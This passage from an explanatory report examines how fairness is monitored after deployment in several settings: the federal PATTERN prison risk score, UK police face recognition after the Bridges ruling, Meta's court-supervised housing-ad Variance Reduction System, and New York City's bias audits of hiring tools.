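The legal duty to review the system every year did not lapse. A separate requirement to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025, but GAO still lists the annual review among the Attorney General's responsibilities. In January 2026, GAO concluded that the department had validated the system as the Act requires, although the latest published review was 17 months old by then. In a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the respondent to a prisoner's petition described PATTERN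 as "reviewed and validated annually".

The missing fifth review would have been the most informative because it was to cover people released in fiscal year 2020, some of whom had served time under PATTERN and may have left prison earlier as a result. Everyone in the first four reviews had left prison before the tool came into use, and the reviewers calculated their scores afterwards. Those reviews therefore show how PATTERN would have performed, but not whether it has been fair to the people whose release it has affected.

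### A dated duty to measure and an undated duty to correct

The Act also provides for updates to PATTERN so that any disparities are "reduced to the greatest extent possible". The government's 2023 and 2024 reviews call this clause a mandate, while a shorter summary by the National Institute of Justice says that revisions "can be made" for this purpose.

Even as a mandate, the clause is much harder to enforce than the duty to review. Anyone can check whether the department published a review this year and whether it compared reoffending between groups, but it is hard to show that a gap of 6.6 points is larger than the smallest one possible. The Act sets no limit on the gap and no date for reducing it, and neither do the 2023 and 2024 reviews.

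The department corrected the problems that had an agreed answer, such as wrong numbers on a scoring sheet. Once the reviewers had found the right values, the bureau had little reason to keep the old ones. Differential prediction has several possible remedies, and all of them have drawbacks. Separate points for each race would treat people with identical records differently. New outcome data take years to collect, and more accurate scores would put more Native American men at medium or high risk.

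The National Institute of Justice points out in its defence that professional testing standards do not demand absolute parity, and that PATTERN has to serve five racial and ethnic groups when most research considers two. These are good reasons not to promise a gap of zero, but weaker reasons for having no target at all. The department could have set a tolerable gap and a date for reaching it, then explained any failure to meet them in the next review.

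The reviews were still worthwhile. Without them, the scoring errors might have gone unnoticed, and nobody outside the government could have known that the gap for Black men was growing. But readers of the reviews could not stop it from growing. In January 2026, the latest version of PATTERN was still 1.3, which used points derived from people who had left prison between 2009 and 2013.

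## Police face recognition in the United Kingdom and a legal duty that does not end at purchase

British equality law requires every public authority, including police forces, to consider discrimination whenever it exercises its functions. This duty is looser than the First Step Act's requirement to test one risk score every year. Unlike the OECD AI Principles, the duty is legally binding, and it lasts for as long as a force uses a system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied it to live face recognition.

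### The Bridges case and the equality duty

South Wales Police began a trial of live face recognition in 2017. Cameras filmed passers-by at public events, and software compared each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020), the force used the system about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras on two of those occasions and challenged their use in court. He lost in September 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds, including that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

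Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires a public authority, when exercising its functions, to "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The Court of Appeal accepted in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) that this is a duty of process and not of outcome. The court relied on earlier cases, which had established that the duty is a continuing one, that an authority can't delegate it, and that an authority must obtain relevant information it lacks. The wording of the Act also supports a continuing duty, because a police force exercises its functions each time it deploys the cameras. The duty is also meant to stop authorities from overlooking relevant information, some of which appears only once a system is in use.

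It mattered in this case that the duty was a continuing one. The force had written only one equality assessment, in April 2017. The lower court had held that nobody had reason to suspect the software of bias at that time. By the appeal hearing, Bridges's lawyer was concentrating on the force's failure to investigate since then. The judges declared that the force had breached the duty on both dates "and on an ongoing basis". They also rejected the idea that the duty should be applied less strictly to a trial deployment, because that is when an authority most needs to gather information.

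### What the force had not found out

The judges ruled that the force had breached its duty by never trying to find out whether the software was biased. They did not find that it was biased, and Bridges had not claimed that it was.

The force's evidence included a constable's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. He saw no bias because 98.5% of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". But calculating a false match rate for each group also requires knowing how many people in that group walked past, and the force deleted their images almost immediately to protect their privacy. The remaining 1.5%, about three false alerts, would mean a low rate for ethnic minorities if they made up a tenth of the crowd, and a high one if they made up a hundredth.

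The force also relied on a statement from an employee of the software's supplier, part of the NEC group. He said the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that the force could not assess bias without those details. The judges thought the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not enable a public authority to meet a duty that the authority could not delegate.

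Two people, including a police officer, also had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges said this safeguard was not enough, because people misidentify faces too and the force could not use it to find out whether its software was biased.

Under the judgment, the force could have complied by checking the software for bias, "directly or by way of independent verification". This was practical because a tester can run photographs of known people through the software and count the errors in each group without seeing the training data. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, has since done this for several police systems.

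### How a match threshold works

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a cut-off called the match threshold. Photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of different people, but the ranges overlap, so raising the threshold reduces false matches and also causes the software to miss more true ones.

Suppose the software tends to give higher similarity scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different white men. At a low threshold, a much larger share of the Black women will be falsely matched. If the police raise the threshold above the highest score of any wrong pair, nobody is falsely matched and the gap disappears, although the software is no better at telling Black women apart. Each extra stored image also adds another chance of a false match.

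### The tests of live face recognition

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, creating roughly 4,000 opportunities for a false match. The National Physical Laboratory compared the footage with about 178,000 custody photographs of other people.

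The table gives the estimated chance that the software would falsely match someone against a London watchlist of 10,000 images. Mansfield calculated these figures from still photographs of the volunteers, and the true match rates from the video.

| Threshold | True match rate | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
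| 0.62 | 82% | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,200 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.60 | 85% | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 4,300 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.58 | 88% | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,100 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |
| 0.56 | 94% | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

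If 10,000 Black women walked past the cameras, the software would falsely match about 11 of them at a threshold of 0.56 and about two at 0.60. Mansfield judged the system equitable at 0.60, the software's default, and recommended using that threshold or a higher one.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, disputed the force's claim that the study showed an absence of bias. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* reports his point that all seven people falsely matched at 0.60 were from ethnic minorities. Mansfield had called the imbalance at that threshold statistically insignificant. But a little under half of the volunteers were white, so if every group had faced the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white was roughly 2%. Fussey chose this comparison after seeing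 the results, which weakens it, but seven people are too few to show that the system was fair.

The police also announced, in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), that performance did not vary between groups in retrospective searches, which compare a photograph from a past incident with stored images. The software always ranked the right person first, but this result covers only people who are in the database. Of the 17 volunteers whose photographs scored 0.56 or more when compared with a stranger's, 11 were Black.

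### Bias in searches of the Police National Database

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, provides a national system for retrospective searches, using software from another company, Cognitec. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a later NPL test, police make about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) compared the 2022 volunteers' photographs with a database of about 180,000 images. The false match rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned a match.

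| Threshold | True match rate, everyone | False match rate, Asian | Black | White | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

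When the match threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in false match rates between Black and white women shrank from about 57 percentage points to 10, while the ratio of their rates rose from about 5 to about 100. The gap in percentage points better shows how many people a higher threshold protects. At 0.90 the gap in false matches was gone, but the software now had a gap in true matches, correctly matching 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. That could mean the police miss more suspects in one group, or fail to identify more missing people.

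A false match in a retrospective search harms someone whose custody photograph is in the database, because the police may treat that person as a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the searched image, so who is wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. When NPL weighted its searches to match the people police arrest, Black women were about 1% of those searched for but 9% of the wrong people ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. White men were 69% of those searched for and 29% of the wrong people ranked first. These shares are only illustrative, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and a real one would not.

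The Home Office would not disclose the threshold the police use, but it says that true matches appeared in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. On the laboratory's figures, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a false match is more likely at any given threshold. The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with the test results at 0.80, where one in ten searches for Black women returned a false match.

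### When the police knew, and what they did with the threshold

In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They also found that Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

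A minister gave the official dates for the NPL test in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). NPL shared draft findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and officials discussed the risks with policing experts. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024. The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and, after an update in October, published it in December.

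The council's documents show that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500. The Home Office's summary and the minister's answer confirm the bias but do not mention the change of threshold, so the account of that change relies on the journalists' reporting.

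More recent figures suggest that the stricter setting was not restored. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, cites police inspectors' figures for the year to 31 March 2026. UK police made 291,341 retrospective searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

The police could therefore remove most of the gap and bring it back within weeks by changing the threshold, while using the same software and database. The surgical models became less fair over the years as patients and outcomes changed, but here fairness depended on a setting the user could choose. Checks for changes in the data or software version would have missed a change in that setting, so an auditor also needs a record of every change to the threshold.

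### The police case and its critics

Police defend the lower threshold on the grounds that a match is only a lead. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces, and the police must look for other evidence before acting. On this view, a false match takes up some staff time, while a missed match may leave a violent offender free. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" from the higher threshold. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

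The fall in leads does not show how many true matches the police lost. NPL's test kept 92% of true matches even at a threshold of 0.90. If police images were as clear as the test photographs, at most about 15 of the 56 searches in every 100 that originally produced leads could have contained a true match, and most of the lost leads would have been wrong. Security camera images are often much less clear, so some true matches may also have fallen below the threshold. The number of confirmed identifications lost would have been better evidence for the police case than the number of possible matches.

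Human review also proved a weaker safeguard than the police had suggested. Inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know facial recognition results were intelligence rather than evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. No wrongful arrests were reported, but that does not account for people whom the police questioned and then released, and nobody knows how many there were.

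Oversight bodies objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias* reports that the elected police and crime commissioners said policing could not be left to "mark its own homework". Liberty (2025), the campaign group that had supported Bridges, objected to the use of the system itself, calling it "deeply troubling" that police had continued to roll out software they knew was biased. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and was unlikely to survive legal scrutiny.

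The equality duty alone may not be enough for such a challenge. South Wales Police breached it by failing to check for bias, although no bias was proved. The police chiefs, by contrast, had test results and weighed them against the loss of leads. Under the principles in *Bridges*, an authority that has rigorously considered the effect on equality may decide how much weight to give it. A court could still find that the chiefs' consideration was not rigorous, or that the searches broke the separate ban on indirect discrimination, which the claimant in *Bridges* did not invoke. But a continuing duty to consider fairness can allow an authority to leave a known gap in place.

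Essex Police paused live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### The replacement

The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says its later versions have much less bias. The Home Office chose instead to buy a new algorithm from another supplier, Idemia, and planned to begin operational testing in early 2026.

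It is unclear whether the new algorithm is in use yet. The inspectors' report of November 2026 describes an algorithm that is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the old one was still in use at least during the inspection.

NPL found settings at which the Idemia algorithm is accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test, the service's fairness will be monitored in use, but the police may change the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the threshold again if forces complained of too few leads. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (November 2026) proposed an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Parliament would have to pass a law to create it.

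## Housing advertisements on Facebook under court-supervised fairness targets

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to bring differences in who saw housing advertisements in the United States within set limits by set dates, and report on them every four months. British police, by contrast, could reopen a fairness gap by moving a threshold, because no outside body had told them how large a gap was acceptable. Five published reviews, covering January 2023 to August 2024, found that Meta met every target. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

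### How an advertisement for everyone reaches only some people

A landlord can aim an advertisement at every adult in a city and still reach mostly one sex or race. Whenever Meta can show a user an advertisement, it runs an auction among those aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

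total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a landlord bids $10 a click, and Meta predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents when the user is a woman and 10 cents when the user is a man. If rival advertisements are worth 15 cents, it wins every auction for women and none for men. A modest difference in predicted interest then excludes all men, even though the landlord did not target by sex.

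The Department of Housing and Urban Development began a case against Meta in 2018, and the Department of Justice sued the company in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. The suit alleged that Meta used data on traits such as race and sex to decide which advertisements were relevant to which users. The Department of Justice announced at the time that the suit also alleged disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a practice disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whatever the intention.

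Meta denied any wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). Under the agreement, it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found users resembling their existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone shown this particular advertisement. Meta weights each eligible person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days, so someone who saw 900 counts three times as much as someone who saw 300.

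Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It does not ask for their race, so it estimates the probability of each race from surname and postal area, and assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the times the advertisement was shown:

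variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience for an advertisement is 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, but these groups receive 72%, 8%, 12% and 8% of its showings. The differences are 12, 7, 3 and 2 percentage points, and the variance is half their sum, or 12%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 showings from White users to the other groups.

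While the advertisement runs, Meta measures the variance repeatedly, and a machine learning model raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. The model receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's race or sex. In the landlord's case, raising the bid by 60% for users the advertisement was under-serving would bring the value of showing it to a man to 16 cents, enough to beat the rivals' 15.

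The metric is a form of selection-rate parity, so Meta can calculate it within hours without knowing who eventually rented a home. Meta remeasures the eligible audience for each advertisement, so the baseline reflects changes in Facebook's users.

### The targets and the published results

Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on the targets in January 2023, after Meta had spent months developing and testing the system. The Department's announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, gave the final targets for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times. By the end of 2023, variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of these advertisements by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. The joint letter to the court (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023) set lower targets for April and August of that year, along with separate targets for a 5% limit and for all advertisements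 shown at least 300 times.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Department accepted it. The first row below comes from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and the others come from four later reports with the same title. Each figure is the share of larger advertisements with a variance of 10% or less.

| Period | Report | Sex: target | Sex: result | Estimated race: target | Estimated race: result |
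|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | Guidehouse, June 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| May–August 2023 | Guidehouse, October 2023 | 87.2% | 94.5% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| September–December 2023 | Guidehouse, March 2024 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| January–April 2024 | Guidehouse, June 2024 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| May–August 2024 | Guidehouse, October 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

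Meta also met all the other targets in every period. At the stricter 5% limit, the share of larger advertisements that passed on estimated race rose from 56.7% to 68.8%. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presents the first of these verifications as a step towards fairness in its advertising, and the Department called the settlement "groundbreaking".

This is good evidence that Meta kept a defined fairness measure within agreed limits for about 20 months. If Meta had missed the targets in one period, the settlement would have required it to explain the likely cause and what it was doing to meet them in the next. After two missed periods in a row, the Department could have started a dispute process that ended in court. The law on the federal prison risk score sets no such deadline for closing a gap.

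Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so although its results matched Meta's exactly in every report, they confirm the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Guidehouse did test Meta's calculations on invented data. Its questions also led Meta to find a software fault that had made more than a quarter of its samples of eligible users smaller than requested in late 2023. The margin on estimated race was only 1.3 percentage points in that period, but Guidehouse calculated that the fault could not have accounted for all of it. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

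The privacy noise mostly made Meta's results look worse. In Guidehouse's first synthetic dataset, it lowered the share of advertisements with a variance of 10% or less from 96.0% to 85.3%. But when Meta processed the same data 30 times, one advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The method is therefore much more reliable for assessing thousands of advertisements together than for determining whether one landlord's advertisement was delivered fairly.

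### What an advertisement could do and still pass

An advertisement can pass while excluding a small group. If Black users make up 8% of the eligible audience and none of them see the advertisement, but it reaches the other groups in proportion to their size, the variance is only 8%. The variance also doesn't show which group was under-served. Every housing advertisement in a city could under-serve Black users by a few points and still pass, although the effect on someone looking for a home would accumulate across advertisements.

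The final targets also allow 19% of larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit on estimated race by any amount. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could therefore meet the target by correcting small advertisements and leaving the largest alone, though they do not say that it did. In their sample of 32,867 political advertisements, used as a stand-in for housing ones, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all showings. In every period, results were slightly better for advertisements shown more than 1,000 times than for the wider set starting at 300, but this is little evidence about the very largest. Guidehouse could have checked whether the largest were left uncorrected, because it had the number of showings for each advertisement.

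Some cases fall outside the measurement entirely:

- Advertisements shown fewer than 300 times have no target.
- Meta leaves out showings to users whose sex is unknown or who live in areas too small for a reliable estimate of race. Guidehouse found too few of these to change the results.
- The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children, but the system corrects only for sex and estimated race.
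- The system checks sex and race separately. If the eligible audience were evenly split on both, an advertisement shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, would have no variance at all.

Errors in estimated race affect the correction as well as the measurement. If Meta assigns many Black users with common surnames to the White group, it will count ads shown to them as ads shown to White users and adjust its bids accordingly. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, but accepted it as standard practice. Wrong guesses about any inferred group usually make a gap look smaller than it is.

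In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a briefing for the US advocacy group Upturn based on Imana and colleagues' study, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that a fairness goal should not depend on past advertising. Meta's baseline does, because it gives more weight to people who have already been shown more advertisements.

### Independent tests of delivery

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Each run lasted a day and had a budget of $20. Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label, so the researchers used advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and arranged them so that they could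 tell from a viewer's location whether the viewer was Black or White.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the system.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements with the system switched on. This is partly circular, because the test can show that delivery is consistent but not that the target is right. However, a separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts were Black, and the advertisements went to Black users 42% of the time.

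On average, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people with the correction system on, and cost 12.0% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups compared saw the advertisement less often. Because Meta counts showings rather than people, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced between the sexes.

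The lower reach was avoidable. When the researchers split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, they reached more people in each group in the large majority of tests. The settlement bars housing advertisers from targeting people by protected traits, so Meta would have to split the budget itself.

Meta had binding targets only for housing, but it had volunteered to apply the system to job and credit advertisements too. The researchers found a much weaker effect there. When they labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of showings went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any label. The test used one advertisement and three audiences, so the evidence is limited, but it fits the view of Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer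 who had brought cases against the company. He told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias was "a question of will" and never of feasibility.

### Job advertisements in the Netherlands and France

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. In October France's Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, found that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements treated men and women differently and amounted to indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Both cases relied on test advertisements placed by the campaign group Global Witness, which had not asked Facebook to favour either sex.

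Neither decision is legally binding. The French body asked Meta to report within three months on what it would do, but it could not impose a numerical target or a reviewer. The American settlement included both, but it covered a different kind of advertisement and applied only in the United States. European regulators could therefore cite it as a working example when asking Meta to correct delivery by sex. Meta can measure that from users' profiles, without having to estimate race.

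### The end of court oversight

The settlement required Meta to keep reporting every four months until its term ended. On the earlier timetable, three more reviews would have come out during 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case listed none of them that December, but the Department had last updated the page on 21 January 2025, so later reviews may exist. The settlement's reporting rules require Meta and Guidehouse to send their findings to the Department, but do not require anyone to publish them.

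Meanwhile, the federal government had turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind part of the case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing court settlements that relied on them. In December, the Department of Justice repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. It is unclear whether the Department reviewed the Meta settlement under the order, or whether this explains the missing reviews.

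Meta's duties lasted only for the settlement's term, which ended on 27 June 2026 unless the parties obtained an extension. Neither side appears to have announced one. It is unclear whether Meta still runs the system for housing advertisements. Meta could have kept the system voluntarily, as it said it would for jobs and credit, but the settlement no longer requires it to meet a target or let a reviewer check whether it does.

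The settlement permanently released Meta from the Fair Housing Act claims the government had over these allegations in June 2022, and barred new lawsuits over them during its term. The Department can so now sue only over later conduct, and the executive order gives disparate-impact cases low priority. Tenants and campaign groups can still sue, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Only Meta has the records of who was shown which advertisements, so these plaintiffs would have to gather their own evidence, probably by buying test advertisements as Imana and colleagues did.

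## Two laws that require checks after release: New York City and the European Union

Meta had to keep its housing advertisements within fairness limits only for the term of a settlement, but a law can impose a duty that lasts as long as people use a system. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout the systems' lifetime.

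Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits after deployment can respond to an event, recur at intervals or run continuously. New York City requires audits at intervals, while the EU's approach is closer to continuous monitoring. The city began enforcing its law in July 2023, so there is evidence of how it works. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so only their wording can be judged for now.

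### Which hiring tools New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The law covers this software only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets that condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

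Suppose a firm ranks applicants by a software score, a written test and an interview, each worth a third of the total. The score counts for no more than either of the other two, so the firm needs no audit, even if the score decides many close cases. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people are not yet candidates.

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company has broken the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who searched for audits soon after the law took effect called this "null compliance".

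### The impact ratio

The law's fairness metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The city's rules give a longer example, which includes these four groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
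| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The ratio measures selection-rate parity. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage.

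Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An audit can therefore reveal that a tool disadvantages Black women in particular, which Meta's system for housing advertisements could not do. But the combined groups are often tiny. In the city's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must publish the group's numbers and give a reason.

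When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a disparity near the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, women are selected a third as often as men, but the ratio in the audit is still 1.00.

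### How long an audit lasts and whose data it uses

Under New York City's law, an employer may not use a tool if more than a year has passed since its latest audit, but the law sets no limit on the age of the data used in the audit. An auditor could therefore use the same records two years in a row, though one who restricts the data to a certain period should explain why.

Including old data in an audit can hide a recent change. Suppose an employer's tool selects half of the most selected group every year. Another group's impact ratio is 0.95 in each of the first two years and 0.70 in the third. If the number of applicants is constant, an audit that combines all three years reports a ratio of about 0.87. The employer has renewed its audit on time and the published ratio is above four-fifths, but the ratio for the latest year is below it.

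The law normally requires audits to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real candidates. These records can come from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The other employers need not have hired for the same kind of job. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, and the city sets no requirements for producing it.

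Auditors may not guess applicants' race or sex the way Meta guessed race. This rule avoids the errors that come with guessing, but it leaves out everyone who declined to answer. The audit must report how many people were left out.

### An audit that nobody can fail

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The city's official guidance says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

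The penalties also depend on whether an employer audits its tool and publishes the result, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.30 on time would owe nothing under this law. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts separately. In theory, an employer that used a tool for a year without an audit could owe more than half a million dollars.

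Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, and a low ratio could prompt a claim under them. The ratio would not settle the claim, because a practice with a disparate impact can be lawful if the employer can justify it. The city therefore had a reason not to make four-fifths a pass mark, but it could still have required employers with a low ratio to investigate it or explain it publicly.

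### What employers have posted

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted one. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the two figures don't show how many companies broke the law.

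Just over half of the audits (53%) contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study of null compliance, which covered 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above that level. The two results are compatible because, with about 30 ratios in each report, a 4% share of low ratios averages slightly more than one per report. A single low ratio in a long table, perhaps for a group of 20 people, is therefore weak evidence of discrimination.

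Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the ratio an audit reports. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the most selected group and 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected all 50 instead, the ratio would be 1.27.

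Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%. The second assumption is more plausible, but the published audits can't confirm it.

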